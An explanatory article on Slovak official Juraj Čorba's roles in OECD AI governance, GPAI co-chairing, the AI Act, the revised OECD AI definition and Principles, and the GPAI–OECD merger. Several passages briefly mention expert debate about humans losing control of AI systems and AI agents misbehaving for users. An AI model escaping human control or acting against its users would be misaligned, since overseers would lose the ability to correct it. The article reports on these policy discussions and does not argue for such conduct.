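# Juraj Čorba's role in OECD, GPAI and EU AI governance

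## Who Juraj Čorba is and which offices he has held

Juraj Čorba is a Slovak lawyer and a senior expert on digital regulation at Slovakia's Ministry of Investments, Regional Development and Informatization, which oversees the country's digital policy. He specializes in AI governance, the laws, standards and international agreements through which governments try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. In 2024 he chaired the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO) at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income democracies that analyses policy and issues standards. The OECD has also described him as co-chair of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that partnered with the OECD in July 2024. He led Slovakia's expert-level negotiations on the AI Act, the European Union's binding law on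 AI.

Čorba holds an expert post at the ministry and is not a politician. He is also not the Slovak government's most senior figure on AI. In autumn 2025 the government had a plenipotentiary for artificial intelligence, Radoslav Štefánek. His review of the state's readiness contributed to *Vízia AI pre Slovensko* (2025), a policy paper from Čorba's ministry (abbreviated MIRRI SR in Slovak) that does not name Čorba.

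### From EU law to artificial intelligence

Čorba studied law and political science at Comenius University in Bratislava and at the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, according to the biography published with *Allure and limits of global governance of AI*, a public event held by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative on 27 November 2024, at which he gave the opening speech. He worked in private practice as a lawyer specialising in the EU's economic regulation. He also represented the Slovak government as its agent before the Court of Justice of the EU. His public biographies don't date either job, so it is unclear which came first.

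Čorba has worked on AI in the ministry's Digital Agenda Section since 2021, according to *Juraj Čorba*, a speaker profile from ITAPA, a Slovak conference on digital government.

By then he had written a book about new technology, the experimental graphic novel *Polys: All Those Worlds*, which came out in Slovakia in 2019 with art by Dávid Marcin. (Some catalogues give the English title as *All These Worlds*.) In the summary by Litcentrum, a Slovak literary site, two highly qualified professionals, named only He and She, analyse the work of Helios, the pseudonymous founder of an anti-technological movement. Followers spread Helios's teachings through social networks and 3D holograms. The two find that the messages have a strange effect on some people, and then begin to suspect that something else is wrong.

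Čorba discussed the book in an interview with the English-language newspaper *The Slovak Spectator*, published on 20 May 2019 as *Can humans adapt to their own creations?* (Liptáková, 2019). The interview is his earliest known public statement on the dilemmas of new technology. He described a story about two security experts who face an anti-technological revolt and, despite their expertise, start to lose their bearings among "coexisting worlds". He said he had wanted to write a story of personal transformation in a contemporary setting. He had come across AI, machine learning and augmented reality about two and a half years earlier, around the end of 2016, when the topics were not yet fashionable. As a lawyer with a background in the social sciences, he found them interesting from legal, ethical and social points of view.

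That describes a writer's curiosity and includes no proposal for regulating AI. The article's more dramatic lines, about machines as a possible threat to mankind and whether people should fear the future, come from Liptáková's introduction, not from Čorba. The novel's plot doesn't establish his politics either. Its heroes work against Helios, a movement that leads a revolt against technology, but a novelist can invent such a movement without taking a side on it.

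### The offices and their dates

Several biographies of Čorba are out of date, including some on official sites. The OECD's *Juraj Čorba*, an undated profile on the organisation's AI policy site, still describes him only as a "member" of AIGO. Yet it lists a blog post of 20 May 2024 among his publications, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative dates his chairmanship from January 2024. In November 2024, the Oxford biography still described him as leading Slovakia's negotiations on the AI Act, which the EU had adopted that June.

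The GPAI title comes from another undated biography, also headed *Juraj Čorba*, on the OECD's events site, which lists him as both chair of AIGO and co-chair of GPAI. In GPAI, however, the chair belongs to a country. The partnership's founding concept note, which GPAI (2024) issued on 26 June, made India and the Slovak Republic co-chairs for the rest of that year, India as GPAI's existing lead chair and the Slovak Republic as chair of AIGO. So Slovakia got its first GPAI seat through the office that Čorba held.

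Slovakia then stayed on for 2025 alongside Serbia, so the title alone does not show which year the biography comes from. When GPAI's ministers met in Belgrade on 4 December 2024, however, Ivan Ivančin, a state secretary (roughly a deputy minister) at Čorba's ministry, spoke for Slovakia as co-chair. The GPAI (2025) record of that meeting lists Ivančin as head of delegation and does not mention Čorba. Most likely, Čorba acted as co-chair at the level of officials, while a politician filled the role at ministerial meetings.

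| Office | Best dated evidence | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Member of AIGO | OECD profile, undated; start of membership unknown | Unknown |
| Chair of AIGO, from January 2024 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, November 2024 | Unknown |
| Co-chair of GPAI, for Slovakia | OECD speaker biography, undated; Slovakia held the seat in 2024 and 2025 | Singapore and South Korea hold the co-chair |
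| Chair of the Reflection Group, in which European policymakers discuss general-purpose AI | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, November 2024 | Unknown |

Slovakia no longer co-chairs GPAI. In May 2025, the Council of the European Union's *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (2025), a note to national delegations, named Serbia and Slovakia as that year's co-chairs. The GPAI (2026) summary of the ministerial meeting in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 lists Josephine Teo of Singapore and Bae Kyunghoon of South Korea as co-chairs, and the Korean news outlet DigitalToday reported that the two countries hold the position for 2026. Nobody seems to have announced a handover date. But under the GPAI concept note, members choose each year's chairs at the last meeting of the previous year, so the change would have come at the turn of 2025 to 2026. The co-chairs could change again in January 2027 under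 the same rule.

Čorba chaired AIGO from January 2024 until at least late November of that year, but it is unclear who chairs it today. In the Belgrade Declaration, which GPAI (2024) published after the December meeting, ministers praise the Slovak Republic as the "2024 Chair" of the working party. That could mean the term lasted one calendar year, but the ministers could equally have been thanking Slovakia for its work in 2024 while its chairmanship continued. The OECD description of AIGO does not name the chair and refers readers to a separate list of officers. In December 2025, MIRRI SR wrote of Slovakia's active representation in AIGO, in GPAI and in the EU's AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the AI Act. A ministry keen to show its influence would probably have mentioned a chairmanship if it still had one, so the omission is weak evidence that Slovakia no longer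 held the post.

### What these bodies do, and what a chair can decide

The OECD can adopt decisions that bind its members, but its main text on AI, the OECD AI Principles, is a Recommendation, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024. Governments that sign up to it make a political commitment that no court can enforce against them. The OECD's influence comes from definitions that lawmakers borrow and from comparisons between countries in which governments don't want to do badly.

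AIGO directs much of this work. According to the OECD, it is a working party under the Digital Policy Committee, and its delegates are mostly national officials responsible for AI policy. They oversee the analysis of national AI strategies, the measurement of AI development, studies of risk and accountability, and foresight work on the technology. The European Commission and representatives of business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community also take part. A working party can prepare a Recommendation, but adopting it requires the agreement of the OECD's governing body, the Council, which sits two levels above AIGO.

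Two OECD groups have used the abbreviation "AIGO". Čorba chaired the official working party, whose creation the OECD timeline of its AI work dates to March 2022. An earlier expert group, chaired by South Korean vice-minister Wonki Min according to the OECD list of participants, prepared the proposal behind the 2019 Principles. The shared abbreviation could easily lead readers to credit Čorba with the Principles, which predate his arrival at the ministry by two years.

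GPAI does not make binding rules either. It has 46 member countries plus the European Union, and the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* describes three governing bodies. The Council brings ministers together to set the general direction. The Plenary meets twice a year to approve reports and the work programme and to admit new members. Between Plenary meetings, a Steering Group prepares proposals but cannot make decisions. GPAI produces analysis, guidance, databases and ministerial declarations. Members' firm obligations are modest, such as adhering to the OECD's Recommendation on AI and, for new members, paying annual dues of 20,000 euros.

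The same chair, or pair of co-chairs, presides over all three layers. Under the GPAI concept note, the chair's power is mostly to organise. The OECD secretariat convenes the meetings and drafts the documents, and consults the chair about dates. The secretariat outlines each report, sends the outline to the Steering Group and the Plenary for comments, then writes the full text and submits it to the Plenary for approval. Approval takes consensus, so one government can hold up a text, and the chair has no vote to break the deadlock. The chair's country is also expected to host the annual ministerial meeting and pay for it. The chair does have a regular place in the Steering Group, where agendas take shape, and a say in when members are close enough to agreement to move on.

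The Belgrade meeting illustrates this well because GPAI's record covers it item by item. Jelena Begović, Serbia's science minister, chaired it. When one member wanted to delete the word "we" from the start of each sentence in the draft declaration, she reported that the change had been made because it did not affect the substance. After a suggestion to add a reference to UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, she reminded delegations of the negotiations behind the draft, noted that members did not fully agree on such a reference, and proposed keeping the negotiated outcome. She had real influence over the text, but when one delegation asked for more time to finish its internal approvals, she could only conclude that the declaration would count as adopted once every delegation was ready.

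That concept note covers GPAI, not AIGO, so it is only an indirect guide to what Čorba could do in the working party. The chair's role is probably similar in both, because GPAI took over the OECD's rules of procedure and the OECD works by consensus. A group of delegations called the Bureau also helps AIGO's chair to steer the working party. In mid-2024 it had 14 members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom.

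In the Council of the European Union, ministers of the 27 member states adopt EU laws, usually together with the European Parliament, after national officials have worked through the text in preparatory groups. (The Council is separate from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation where Čorba negotiated an AI treaty for Slovakia.) An EU regulation such as the AI Act binds companies and public authorities directly. Most laws pass by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Larger countries can therefore outvote Slovakia in the Council, whereas it can block an OECD text by itself. The country holding the rotating six-month presidency chairs most Council meetings. Slovakia did not hold the presidency during the AI Act negotiations, so Čorba took part as one of 27 national negotiators, not as a chair.

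### Whose view a text expresses

Čorba spoke or signed as an office-holder in most of what carries his name, often with others, which limits what anyone can conclude about his own opinions. The firmest evidence is what he said or wrote alone, like the 2019 interview. A co-signed text shows that he was willing to sign it, but not which sentences he wrote. For instance, he wrote the May 2024 blog post on the revised OECD Principles with Yoichi Iida, Audrey Plonk and Karine Perset. The OECD states that the opinions in the post are the authors' own and not necessarily those of the organisation, which makes it better evidence of his views than an official document would be.

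Slides he presents as chair or as a ministry expert are even weaker evidence of his own views, because an official in those roles sets out the institution's line whether or not he would have chosen it. Decisions an institution took while he held office should be attributed to the governments that agreed to them. More than 40 delegations produced the Belgrade Declaration, and his chairing a related working party that year is no reason to attribute any line of it to him.

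## The OECD definition of an AI system and the revised AI Principles

The OECD changed its Recommendation on AI twice in six months, once shortly before Čorba became chair of AIGO and once shortly after. Both times the text went from AIGO through the Digital Policy Committee to the OECD Council. According to the background text to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the committee approved a new definition of an "AI system" in a joint session with AIGO on 16 October 2023, and the Council adopted it on 8 November. The Council adopted the wider revision of the Principles at its ministerial meeting on 3 May 2024.

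When the Council adopted the Principles in May 2019, it told the committee to report within five years on how governments were applying them. Delegates separated the definition from that review and revised it first. In a short explanation of the change, the OECD said that the definition had to keep up with generative AI and that a quick revision could still inform rules that the European Union and Japan were writing.

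When the definition changed, Čorba was probably already an AIGO delegate, since a working party would be unlikely to choose a chair it did not know. He had been chair for about four months when ministers met in May 2024, so he led the working party through the last stage of the review. Much of the preparation took place before he became chair. AIGO delegates received a questionnaire for the review in December 2023, according to the OECD's (2024) report to ministers. During the same period he was negotiating the AI Act for Slovakia, and the Act's negotiators adopted the new OECD definition. He could follow the text at both the OECD and the EU, but there is no evidence that he drafted any of it in either place.

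### Three definitions compared

The 2019 definition described a machine that pursues objectives set by people and makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. The 2023 version no longer requires that people set the objectives, and it adds a requirement about how the machine produces its output. Article 3(1) of the AI Act follows the 2023 version closely but treats autonomy differently.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, November 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(1) |
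|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Human-defined | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit |
| Inference | Not mentioned | System infers from its input how to generate outputs | Same as OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds content | Same as OECD 2023 |
| Environment affected | Real or virtual | Physical or virtual | Physical or virtual |
| Autonomy | Systems operate with "varying levels" | Systems differ in their level | System operates with "varying levels" |
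| Adaptiveness after deployment | Not mentioned | Systems differ in their level | System "may" show it |

The change to objectives reflects how developers now build AI systems. The OECD gives protecting lives as an example of an implicit objective, since engineers may program a self-driving car to obey traffic rules without writing that aim down. A chatbot such as ChatGPT acquires its objectives partly by imitating human text and partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of its answers to train it.

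Inference matters most for deciding what counts as AI, but the OECD explains it loosely. The OECD says a system infers when it computes an output by running input from its environment through one or more models and algorithms. An image classifier does this when it passes the pixels of a photograph through a neural network and returns a label. Adding "content" mattered less because the OECD already considered text and images a subset of the listed outputs, and added the word only to remove doubt.

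The AI Act kept the phrase about operating with "varying levels" of autonomy, which the OECD had just dropped because a reader might think that a single system's autonomy rises and falls over time. EU legislators also made autonomy a requirement, so a system needs at least some independence from human involvement to fall under the Act. The OECD text mentions autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence that only describes how AI systems differ from one another.

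A simple tax calculator shows how the OECD's 2019 and 2023 definitions differ. Suppose it applies a rate of 20 percent to income up to a limit and 30 percent above it. Under the 2019 definition, it arguably counts as AI if a tax office uses it to set people's bills, because it makes decisions for an objective that people defined, and the definition doesn't specify how a system must make them. The 2023 definition seems to exclude it, since the program applies a formula and infers nothing. But the OECD's explanation treats rules as a possible input, and someone could call the formula a model. Recital 12 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage in its preamble, removes most of this doubt by excluding systems that only execute rules defined by people alone.

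A spam filter trained on labelled emails is an AI system under all three texts. It is adaptive if it keeps learning when users mark messages as junk, but neither the 2023 definition nor the Act requires adaptiveness, so a filter that stops learning before release still qualifies.

A chatbot fits the 2019 definition awkwardly because nobody fully defined its objectives, and a poem it writes is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. Both later definitions plainly cover it. But the AI Act also regulates the large model underneath the chatbot, using a separate definition of a "general-purpose AI model" that did not come from the OECD. The shared definition therefore does not determine who falls under some of the Act's most contested rules.

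### The revision of May 2024

The OECD (2024) announced the revised Principles with 47 adherents: its 38 members, eight other countries and the EU. Giardini and Fritz (2024), in *The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles*, compared the old and new versions of the five values-based principles and found three new provisions. Two of them concern false information. AI developers and users should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, and there should be mechanisms to strengthen "information integrity", meaning people's ability to get accurate information from a range of sources. Both include a reminder to respect freedom of expression.

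The third is about safety. If an AI system risks causing undue harm or "exhibits undesired behaviour", people should be able to override it, repair it or take it out of service safely. In their report to ministers, officials traced this idea to discussions about humans losing control over AI systems, a central subject of the United Kingdom's summit in November 2023.

Smaller changes included an explicit mention of environmental sustainability, added because of the energy and water that AI consumes. "Human determination" became "human agency and oversight", and safeguards now have to cover misuse, intentional or not. In its recommendation on the policy environment, the OECD now also asks governments for "interoperable" governance, meaning that countries' frameworks should be compatible and able to deal with common problems. The OECD distinguishes this from technical interoperability between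 machines.

The OECD also moved the text on risk management and traceability (keeping records of data and decisions) from the principle on safety to the one on accountability. Giardini and Fritz sort 74 kinds of regulatory requirement from laws around the world under the five principles. The move raised the share belonging to accountability by about 8 points to 32 percent, though no country had changed a law. The revision can therefore affect measurements of how well governments implement a given principle.

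### Shared definitions and voluntary principles

*Evolving with innovation*, an OECD blog post that Čorba co-signed in May 2024, defends the revised Principles and came out seventeen days after ministers adopted them. His three co-authors were close to the process. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #58 Collaborating for Trustworthy AI* lists Yoichi Iida as chair of the OECD's digital policy committee, and Audrey Plonk and Karine Perset were OECD officials. The post is promotional and calls the Principles a "universal blueprint", but it contains three arguments worth testing.

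The central argument is that, as the EU, the Council of Europe, Japan and the United States build the OECD's definitions into their own rules, those rules can be "different but not conflicting". With this interoperability, technology can cross borders even if countries regulate it differently.

This holds fairly well for which products the rules cover, but poorly for what they require. For example, software for screening job applicants is an AI system in Bratislava and, under the OECD definition, in London too. In Bratislava, the AI Act classes it as high-risk, which brings requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The British approach, as the OECD described it in April 2024, consists of non-binding principles that each regulator applies in its own sector. A company selling the software in both cities avoids a dispute over whether it is AI, but still faces two different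 sets of expectations. To go beyond a shared definition, governments would need to accept each other's tests or certificates, or at least agree on which uses are dangerous.

The alignment is incomplete even on scope, as the tax calculator and the general-purpose AI model show. A common definition is still useful. Without one, governments could hardly compare AI statistics or pool accident reports, and negotiators would have to agree on what an AI system is at the start of every treaty. The Council of Europe's AI treaty also uses the OECD definition.

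The authors also argue that voluntary principles "work for everyone" because governments can adapt them to local conditions and introduce them at a manageable pace, yet still make a strong commitment by adopting them. The OECD's own monitoring gives this some support. Few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017. By January 2024, 41 of the 46 adhering countries had one and three more were preparing one. The OECD's database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Italy, South Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that they had drawn on the Principles in their strategies, and Israel and the United Kingdom based their approaches to regulation on them.

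Those figures measure activity. National officials report initiatives twice a year, and the OECD sorts them under the Principles. A government that funds AI research to promote economic growth counts as implementing the principle on research, even if none of its officials have read it. In the 2024 report, the OECD found that "evidence indicates progress" on all ten principles and recommendations, a result too uniform to be very informative. The OECD also noted that few countries evaluate their own strategies.

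The questionnaire to governments is more revealing. Most of those who replied were positive about the Principles. Some said their main difficulty was turning general principles into practical measures, and others mentioned a lack of money or technical knowledge. Several wrote that the Principles might not be enough to address the risks of AI and that regulation was also needed. But the chart of the opportunities that governments saw in generative AI is based on 17 replies, and the chart of risks on seven, so "most Adherents" in the report's discussion of the main risks may mean four or five governments.

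The Principles have worked as a common vocabulary and a starting point for national policy. It is still unclear whether they have changed how anyone builds or uses AI, and the monitoring wasn't designed to measure this. The OECD has since tried to address the complaint that the Principles are vague. Its *AI Risk & Accountability* page lists guidance for businesses on managing AI risks, from March 2026, and a toolkit from June 2026 meant to help governments turn the Principles into action.

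### Tangible risks, hypothetical risks and the AI Futures group

In their third argument, Čorba and his co-authors wrote that the Principles deal with "tangible" risks such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations. They argued that leaving hypothetical scenarios to separate horizon-scanning work, which looks at what is likely in the medium term, keeps the Principles practical.

The OECD's body for the second task was the Expert Group on AI Futures, which first met in July 2023 with 54 experts and three co-chairs: the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein, a German government official. Čorba's OECD profile names him as a member, but he is not on the participant list that the OECD (2023) published for the first meeting. AIGO helped to shape the group's plans and was due to review its main report before publication, so by mid-2024 Čorba's role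 as chair of AIGO also linked him to the group's work.

Members disagreed from the start about how much attention to give to artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most tasks. They still disagreed when the group met on 25 June 2024, straight after two days of AIGO meetings. Some members asked what governments should do if such systems arrived by 2027, and wanted a separate line of work on keeping them under human control, according to the OECD's summary (2024). Others thought the subject already got too much attention and suspected large technology companies of promoting it to attract funding. One proposed studying "mediocre futures", in which a few abilities improve dramatically while familiar faults remain. The group met under the Chatham House Rule, which forbids attributing remarks to individuals, so none of these opinions can be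 attributed to Čorba.

The group's work does not fit the article's division between tangible and speculative risks. By June 2024 the group had collected 21 possible benefits of future AI, 38 risks and 66 policy options, and was narrowing each list to ten. *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), which the OECD published in November, included more sophisticated cyberattacks and disinformation in its ten priority risks. The article had put cybersecurity among the tangible risks that the Principles already covered, but some forms of that risk are evidently still speculative.

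The debate about loss of control also influenced the Principles, leading to the new provision on overriding AI systems. In 2024, loss of control was among the most hypothetical risks in AI policy. Ministers had therefore already included a response to a speculative risk when the four authors wrote that the Principles dealt with tangible ones.

There is still a reasonable case for their approach. The Principles went five years between their adoption and their first full review, and a text that governments revise so rarely shouldn't follow every new scenario. The approach's weakness is that the technology changes quickly. In 2024 the group discussed "agentic" AI, systems that carry out tasks with growing autonomy, as a subject for foresight. Companies now sell such agents as ordinary products, and the agents' misbehaviour is a practical problem for users. The revised Principles still cover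 this problem because the phrase "undesired behaviour" is broad, but the argument made for them has held up less well.

The group also looked for ways to decide when a possible risk should trigger action. At its November 2024 meeting, researchers presented a survey of 166 experts on risk thresholds, the levels of capability or danger beyond which a developer or government must act. Respondents agreed that neither companies nor governments should set the thresholds alone (OECD, 2025). They also saw the lack of reliable methods for estimating the risks and measuring what the models can do as a basic obstacle.

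### Čorba before the Competition Committee

Čorba made his most detailed recorded remarks on the AI industry on 13 June 2024, when he spoke first, as chair of AIGO, at an OECD Competition Committee hearing on AI. The OECD's *Summary of the Hearing on Artificial intelligence, data and competition* (2025) paraphrases his presentation, so the wording is the secretariat's, though the emphasis may be his.

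He began with the new definition and the principle that governments should adapt their rules to encourage innovation and competition. He said the key benefits of AI were not yet confirmed, a less enthusiastic view than that of the article he had co-signed three weeks earlier. He then described the chain of activities from investment to the finished product. Research, skills and venture capital were unevenly spread across countries, he said, and the growing cost and complexity of training models could keep new competitors out.

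Competition authorities usually examine one activity at a time, such as online search or cloud computing. Čorba's most specific proposal was that they also analyze whole companies, because a large technology firm can use its position in one market to expand into another. He pointed to such firms moving into finance. He also thought that partnerships between established companies and model developers, such as the one between Microsoft and OpenAI, needed new kinds of analysis beyond traditional competition law. Finally, he asked how ordinary antitrust law, which deals with abuses after they happen, should relate to the EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest platforms in advance.

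The committee's chair, Frédéric Jenny, asked whether companies might be using partnerships as a substitute for mergers, which authorities can review. France's delegate argued that existing antitrust tools could deal with partnerships effectively within the current EU framework. The EU's delegate wanted authorities to watch such deals closely, but cautioned that an agreement between a large firm and a small one has a different effect from one between two very large firms.

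The hearing's conclusions were closer to the French position than to Čorba's. In the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Hearing on Artificial intelligence, data and competition* (2025), the secretariat described the generative AI market as largely competitive at the time and said it was too early to tell whether authorities needed additional tools. There was broad agreement that authorities should monitor the market and hire people with the skills to understand it. The OECD held another session in December 2025, on how AI affects competition in the industries that use it. Apart from his Oxford speech in November 2024, Čorba does not seem to have made any later public remarks on generative AI or the most advanced models.

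## How GPAI was joined to the OECD

Three weeks after Čorba spoke to the Competition Committee, ministers in New Delhi announced that GPAI would merge with the OECD's work on AI. GPAI was four years old and had operated for the previous six months under a temporary extension of its hosting agreement.

GPAI began as a Canadian idea for an International Panel on AI that would resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. France joined the effort, and the two countries announced it in 2019, according to the OECD (2024). Every G7 member except the United States supported it at the Biarritz summit that year, according to *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings. The United States joined in 2020, partly to shape the new body and partly to build a coalition that would isolate China.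 The name changed because the Trump administration did not want any association with the climate panel. GPAI launched in June 2020 with the EU and 14 countries, not including Slovakia, as founding members.

From the start, participants disagreed about what GPAI was for. Many of its experts expected to recommend policy, but the US and some large European governments insisted that setting norms was a job for officials, at places like the OECD, and that GPAI should build practical tools. According to Brookings, the confusion frustrated the experts and left GPAI with few useful outputs. Meanwhile, the OECD's expert network was helping produce a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a way to track accidents.

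### Why the members chose to merge

The immediate reason for joining GPAI to the OECD was administrative. The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France that ended in December 2023. Members failed to negotiate a replacement, so they extended the arrangement to 30 June 2024. A working group, which initially had 18 members, met five times between January and May. It proposed either moving the secretariat out of the OECD or creating a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. GPAI's Executive Council chose the partnership on 7 March. Ministers received the final concept note on or after 26 June and had until 28 June to comment, and silence counted as approval.

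In the note, GPAI argued that a merger would reduce duplication and costs. The two organisations did duplicate work. For example, GPAI had an expert group on data governance, and the OECD had one on AI, data and privacy. Their secretariats also overlapped.

The saving is clearest for countries outside the OECD, whose annual contribution would fall from 54,000 euros to 20,000. OECD members would pay through the organisation's core budget. Only six countries owed the fee at the start, for a total of 120,000 euros a year. Brookings estimates that a new international body costs at least five to seven million dollars a year, so these fees could not support GPAI alone. The merger gave GPAI steadier funding but made it financially dependent on the OECD.

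The six countries were Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. With the 38 OECD members, they made up the original 44. The EU also takes part. Under the concept note, all of them would have "equal footing", meaning no distinction between OECD members and others in discussions, decisions or the choice of projects. The OECD was also arranging for citizens of all member countries to be eligible for jobs in the secretariat.

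This equality does not fully extend to the budget. GPAI approves its own budget, but that budget is also part of the overall OECD budget, which OECD members adopt. India, for example, can block a GPAI report, but because it is not an OECD member, it has no vote on most of the money that pays the staff who write the report.

### Who sits in the new bodies

Representatives of business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community sit alongside governments in GPAI's Steering Group. They can also speak in the Plenary but have no part in the Plenary's decisions. The chair is chosen each year by consensus, and any member country or the EU can hold the post.

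For the rest of 2024, the Steering Group combined the five governments on GPAI's old steering committee with the 14 members of AIGO's Bureau. Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to both, so the group had 16 members, including the EU. India and Serbia were the only non-OECD countries. Although the partnership's members had equal standing, the group that prepared its work in the first months was drawn mostly from the working party that Čorba chaired.

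The expert community, formed by merging GPAI's experts with the OECD's network, now has more than 500 specialists. Governments nominate them, and the secretariat can invite others to balance regions, disciplines and genders. Three research centres, in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo, run practical projects with money from their own governments. An expert report can carry the GPAI name only if the Plenary approves it. Experts who want to work outside the agreed programme must use a separate "affiliated" brand, give governments three weeks to comment and find their own funding. These rules make it clearer who speaks for the members, but they also make it harder for experts to publish work that a government dislikes under GPAI's name.

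A country that wants to join GPAI must adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI and be able to nominate knowledgeable experts. According to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*, it must also show that it actively promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights", at home and abroad. Existing members see the application form and may invite the applicant to meetings while they decide. Admission requires consensus, so any member can block it.

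### What Slovakia and Čorba did as co-chair

At the Belgrade summit in December 2024, OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann thanked India and Slovakia for "steering the development" of the partnership as co-chairs. India had chaired GPAI while its members negotiated the merger. It also chaired the ministerial meeting in New Delhi on 3 July, where ministers from Japan and Serbia spoke as the outgoing and incoming chairs, according to the Press Information Bureau's *GPAI members come to a consensus about the future vision of GPAI* (2024). Slovakia, which owed its seat to the AIGO chair, became co-chair only after the members had approved the merger.

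Cormann's thanks therefore most likely refer to the second half of 2024, when the partnership had to start working. Čorba may have helped to prepare the merger earlier, since AIGO was the OECD body most directly affected, but there is no public evidence of it. The countries on GPAI's working group negotiated the design, and the secretariat drafted it.

The co-chairs' main task was to lead the Steering Group up to the first Plenary, in Paris on 12 and 13 November. Delegates there had to choose a new Steering Group and a country to co-chair with Serbia in 2025, and evidently settled on Slovakia. Slovakia's second term, unlike its first, needed every member's agreement, which suggests at least that no government was unhappy enough with its work to object.

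The AI Futures group also met around the time of the Plenary, and its members were still divided over loss of control over AI. Most were reluctant to make it a near-term priority, but planning around different scenarios had wide support, according to Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge* (2024), written by Daniel Faggella, a participant who heads a market research firm. Speaking by video, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented findings from a forthcoming report on AI risks.

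### From Belgrade to New Delhi

The Belgrade summit drew more than 130 delegates, according to the Government of Serbia's *Serbia seeks best possible starting position in new industrial revolution*. Cormann described planned work to them, including a toolkit for applying the OECD AI Principles, an index comparing countries' AI environments, a database of cloud computing resources, a common way to report AI incidents and a technical standard for measuring AI's environmental impact.

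Ministers agreed on less in Belgrade than they had in New Delhi in July, when GPAI ministers reaffirmed their commitment to both UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and the OECD's own recommendation (GPAI, 2024). In Belgrade, even mentioning the UNESCO text was disputed, and one delegation put in writing how it understood the word "gender" in the declaration. The merger had brought in OECD countries that had never belonged to GPAI, which may partly explain the disagreement.

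Ivan Ivančin, the state secretary who spoke for Slovakia in Belgrade, said the country wanted to keep its "leading role" in the global management of AI during its second term and would host the next Council (Galjuš, *Slovakia wants to continue leading global AI governance*). Michal Ilko, a director general at Čorba's ministry, also promoted the coming summit in ITAPA's *Opening speech*. In 2025, Slovakia and Serbia joined France in hosting a GPAI ministerial meeting in Paris, according to Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*. The report is undated, but the meeting probably coincided with the AI Action Summit there in February.

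In May 2025, Slovakia told the Council of the European Union that the GPAI summit would take place in Bratislava on 25 and 26 November. Ministers would adopt a "Bratislava Declaration" setting directions for 2026. The first day would cover what AI can do and the computing power, energy and cooling it needs. The second would cover investment, safety and ways to share the benefits with developing countries. ANTARA, Indonesia's news agency, reported that Slovakia's ambassador in Jakarta discussed cooperation with the Indonesian government before the event.

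The summit does not seem to have gone ahead as planned. Bratislava did host an AI forum from 24 to 26 November, but Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, describes its three events as a high-level summit on AI, a ministerial meeting on AI in education and an OECD forum on education and skills. GPAI ministers may have met during the forum, but the OECD's *GPAI Declarations* includes no declaration from Bratislava, and its latest text is still the one from Belgrade. Neither Slovakia nor the OECD appears to have explained the change.

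The Council next met in New Delhi in February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit, and welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as members. The new co-chairs issued a summary instead of a declaration. A summary is weaker because chairs can write one without getting every government to agree on the wording.

### Influence, independence and shared values

In that summary, GPAI (2026) reported that ministers had stressed the partnership's "growing relevance and influence". Their evidence was that more countries wanted to join. They also credited GPAI with connecting research and policy and bringing technical developments to policymakers' attention.

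GPAI's output is a better test of its usefulness than its new members, because a country may join for the contacts or the prestige. The toolkit that Cormann promised in Belgrade appeared in June 2026. The co-chairs' summary mentions new live data on computing capacity, but not the environmental standard or the index. GPAI also took on work on the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative under which companies report voluntarily on how they follow a code of conduct for advanced AI. These services are useful to officials and, judging by Brookings' account of the old GPAI, are more than it delivered. There is still little public evidence that they have changed a law or a company's behaviour.

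The Brookings commentary, published two months before the first Plenary, made optimistic predictions about the merger. Those about funding have proved the most accurate, since the OECD's budget removed the uncertainty that had driven away GPAI's staff. The prediction that the new body would be "small enough to be agile" looks doubtful, because more than 40 governments must agree on every report and the Council has adopted no declaration since its first year.

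GPAI's independence is harder to judge. In December 2023, its ministers promised to strengthen its "unique and independent identity". Seven months later, they placed it under the OECD's secretariat and rules of procedure. In Belgrade, they confirmed that its official name was GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty". But GPAI had not been very independent before the merger either. According to Brookings, the centres in Montreal and Paris oversaw all the substantive work, and other members felt that Canada and France were in control. The merger probably gave most governments more influence over GPAI, but GPAI itself lost the ability to act independently.

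Saudi Arabia's admission raises a more basic question about values. In the Belgrade Declaration, GPAI ministers listed individual liberty, democracy, the rule of law and human rights as their "shared core values". Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy whose courts have imposed long prison sentences for social media posts. The co-chairs answered that GPAI expands "on the basis of shared values" and benefits from diverse national perspectives. One can also argue that the entry conditions concern a country's AI policy, not its political system, and that rules for AI will achieve little if large investors in the technology stay outside. But the conditions explicitly mention human rights, and members do not seem to have published why they decided that Saudi Arabia met them. Since admission requires consensus, every existing member, including Slovakia, shares responsibility for the decision.

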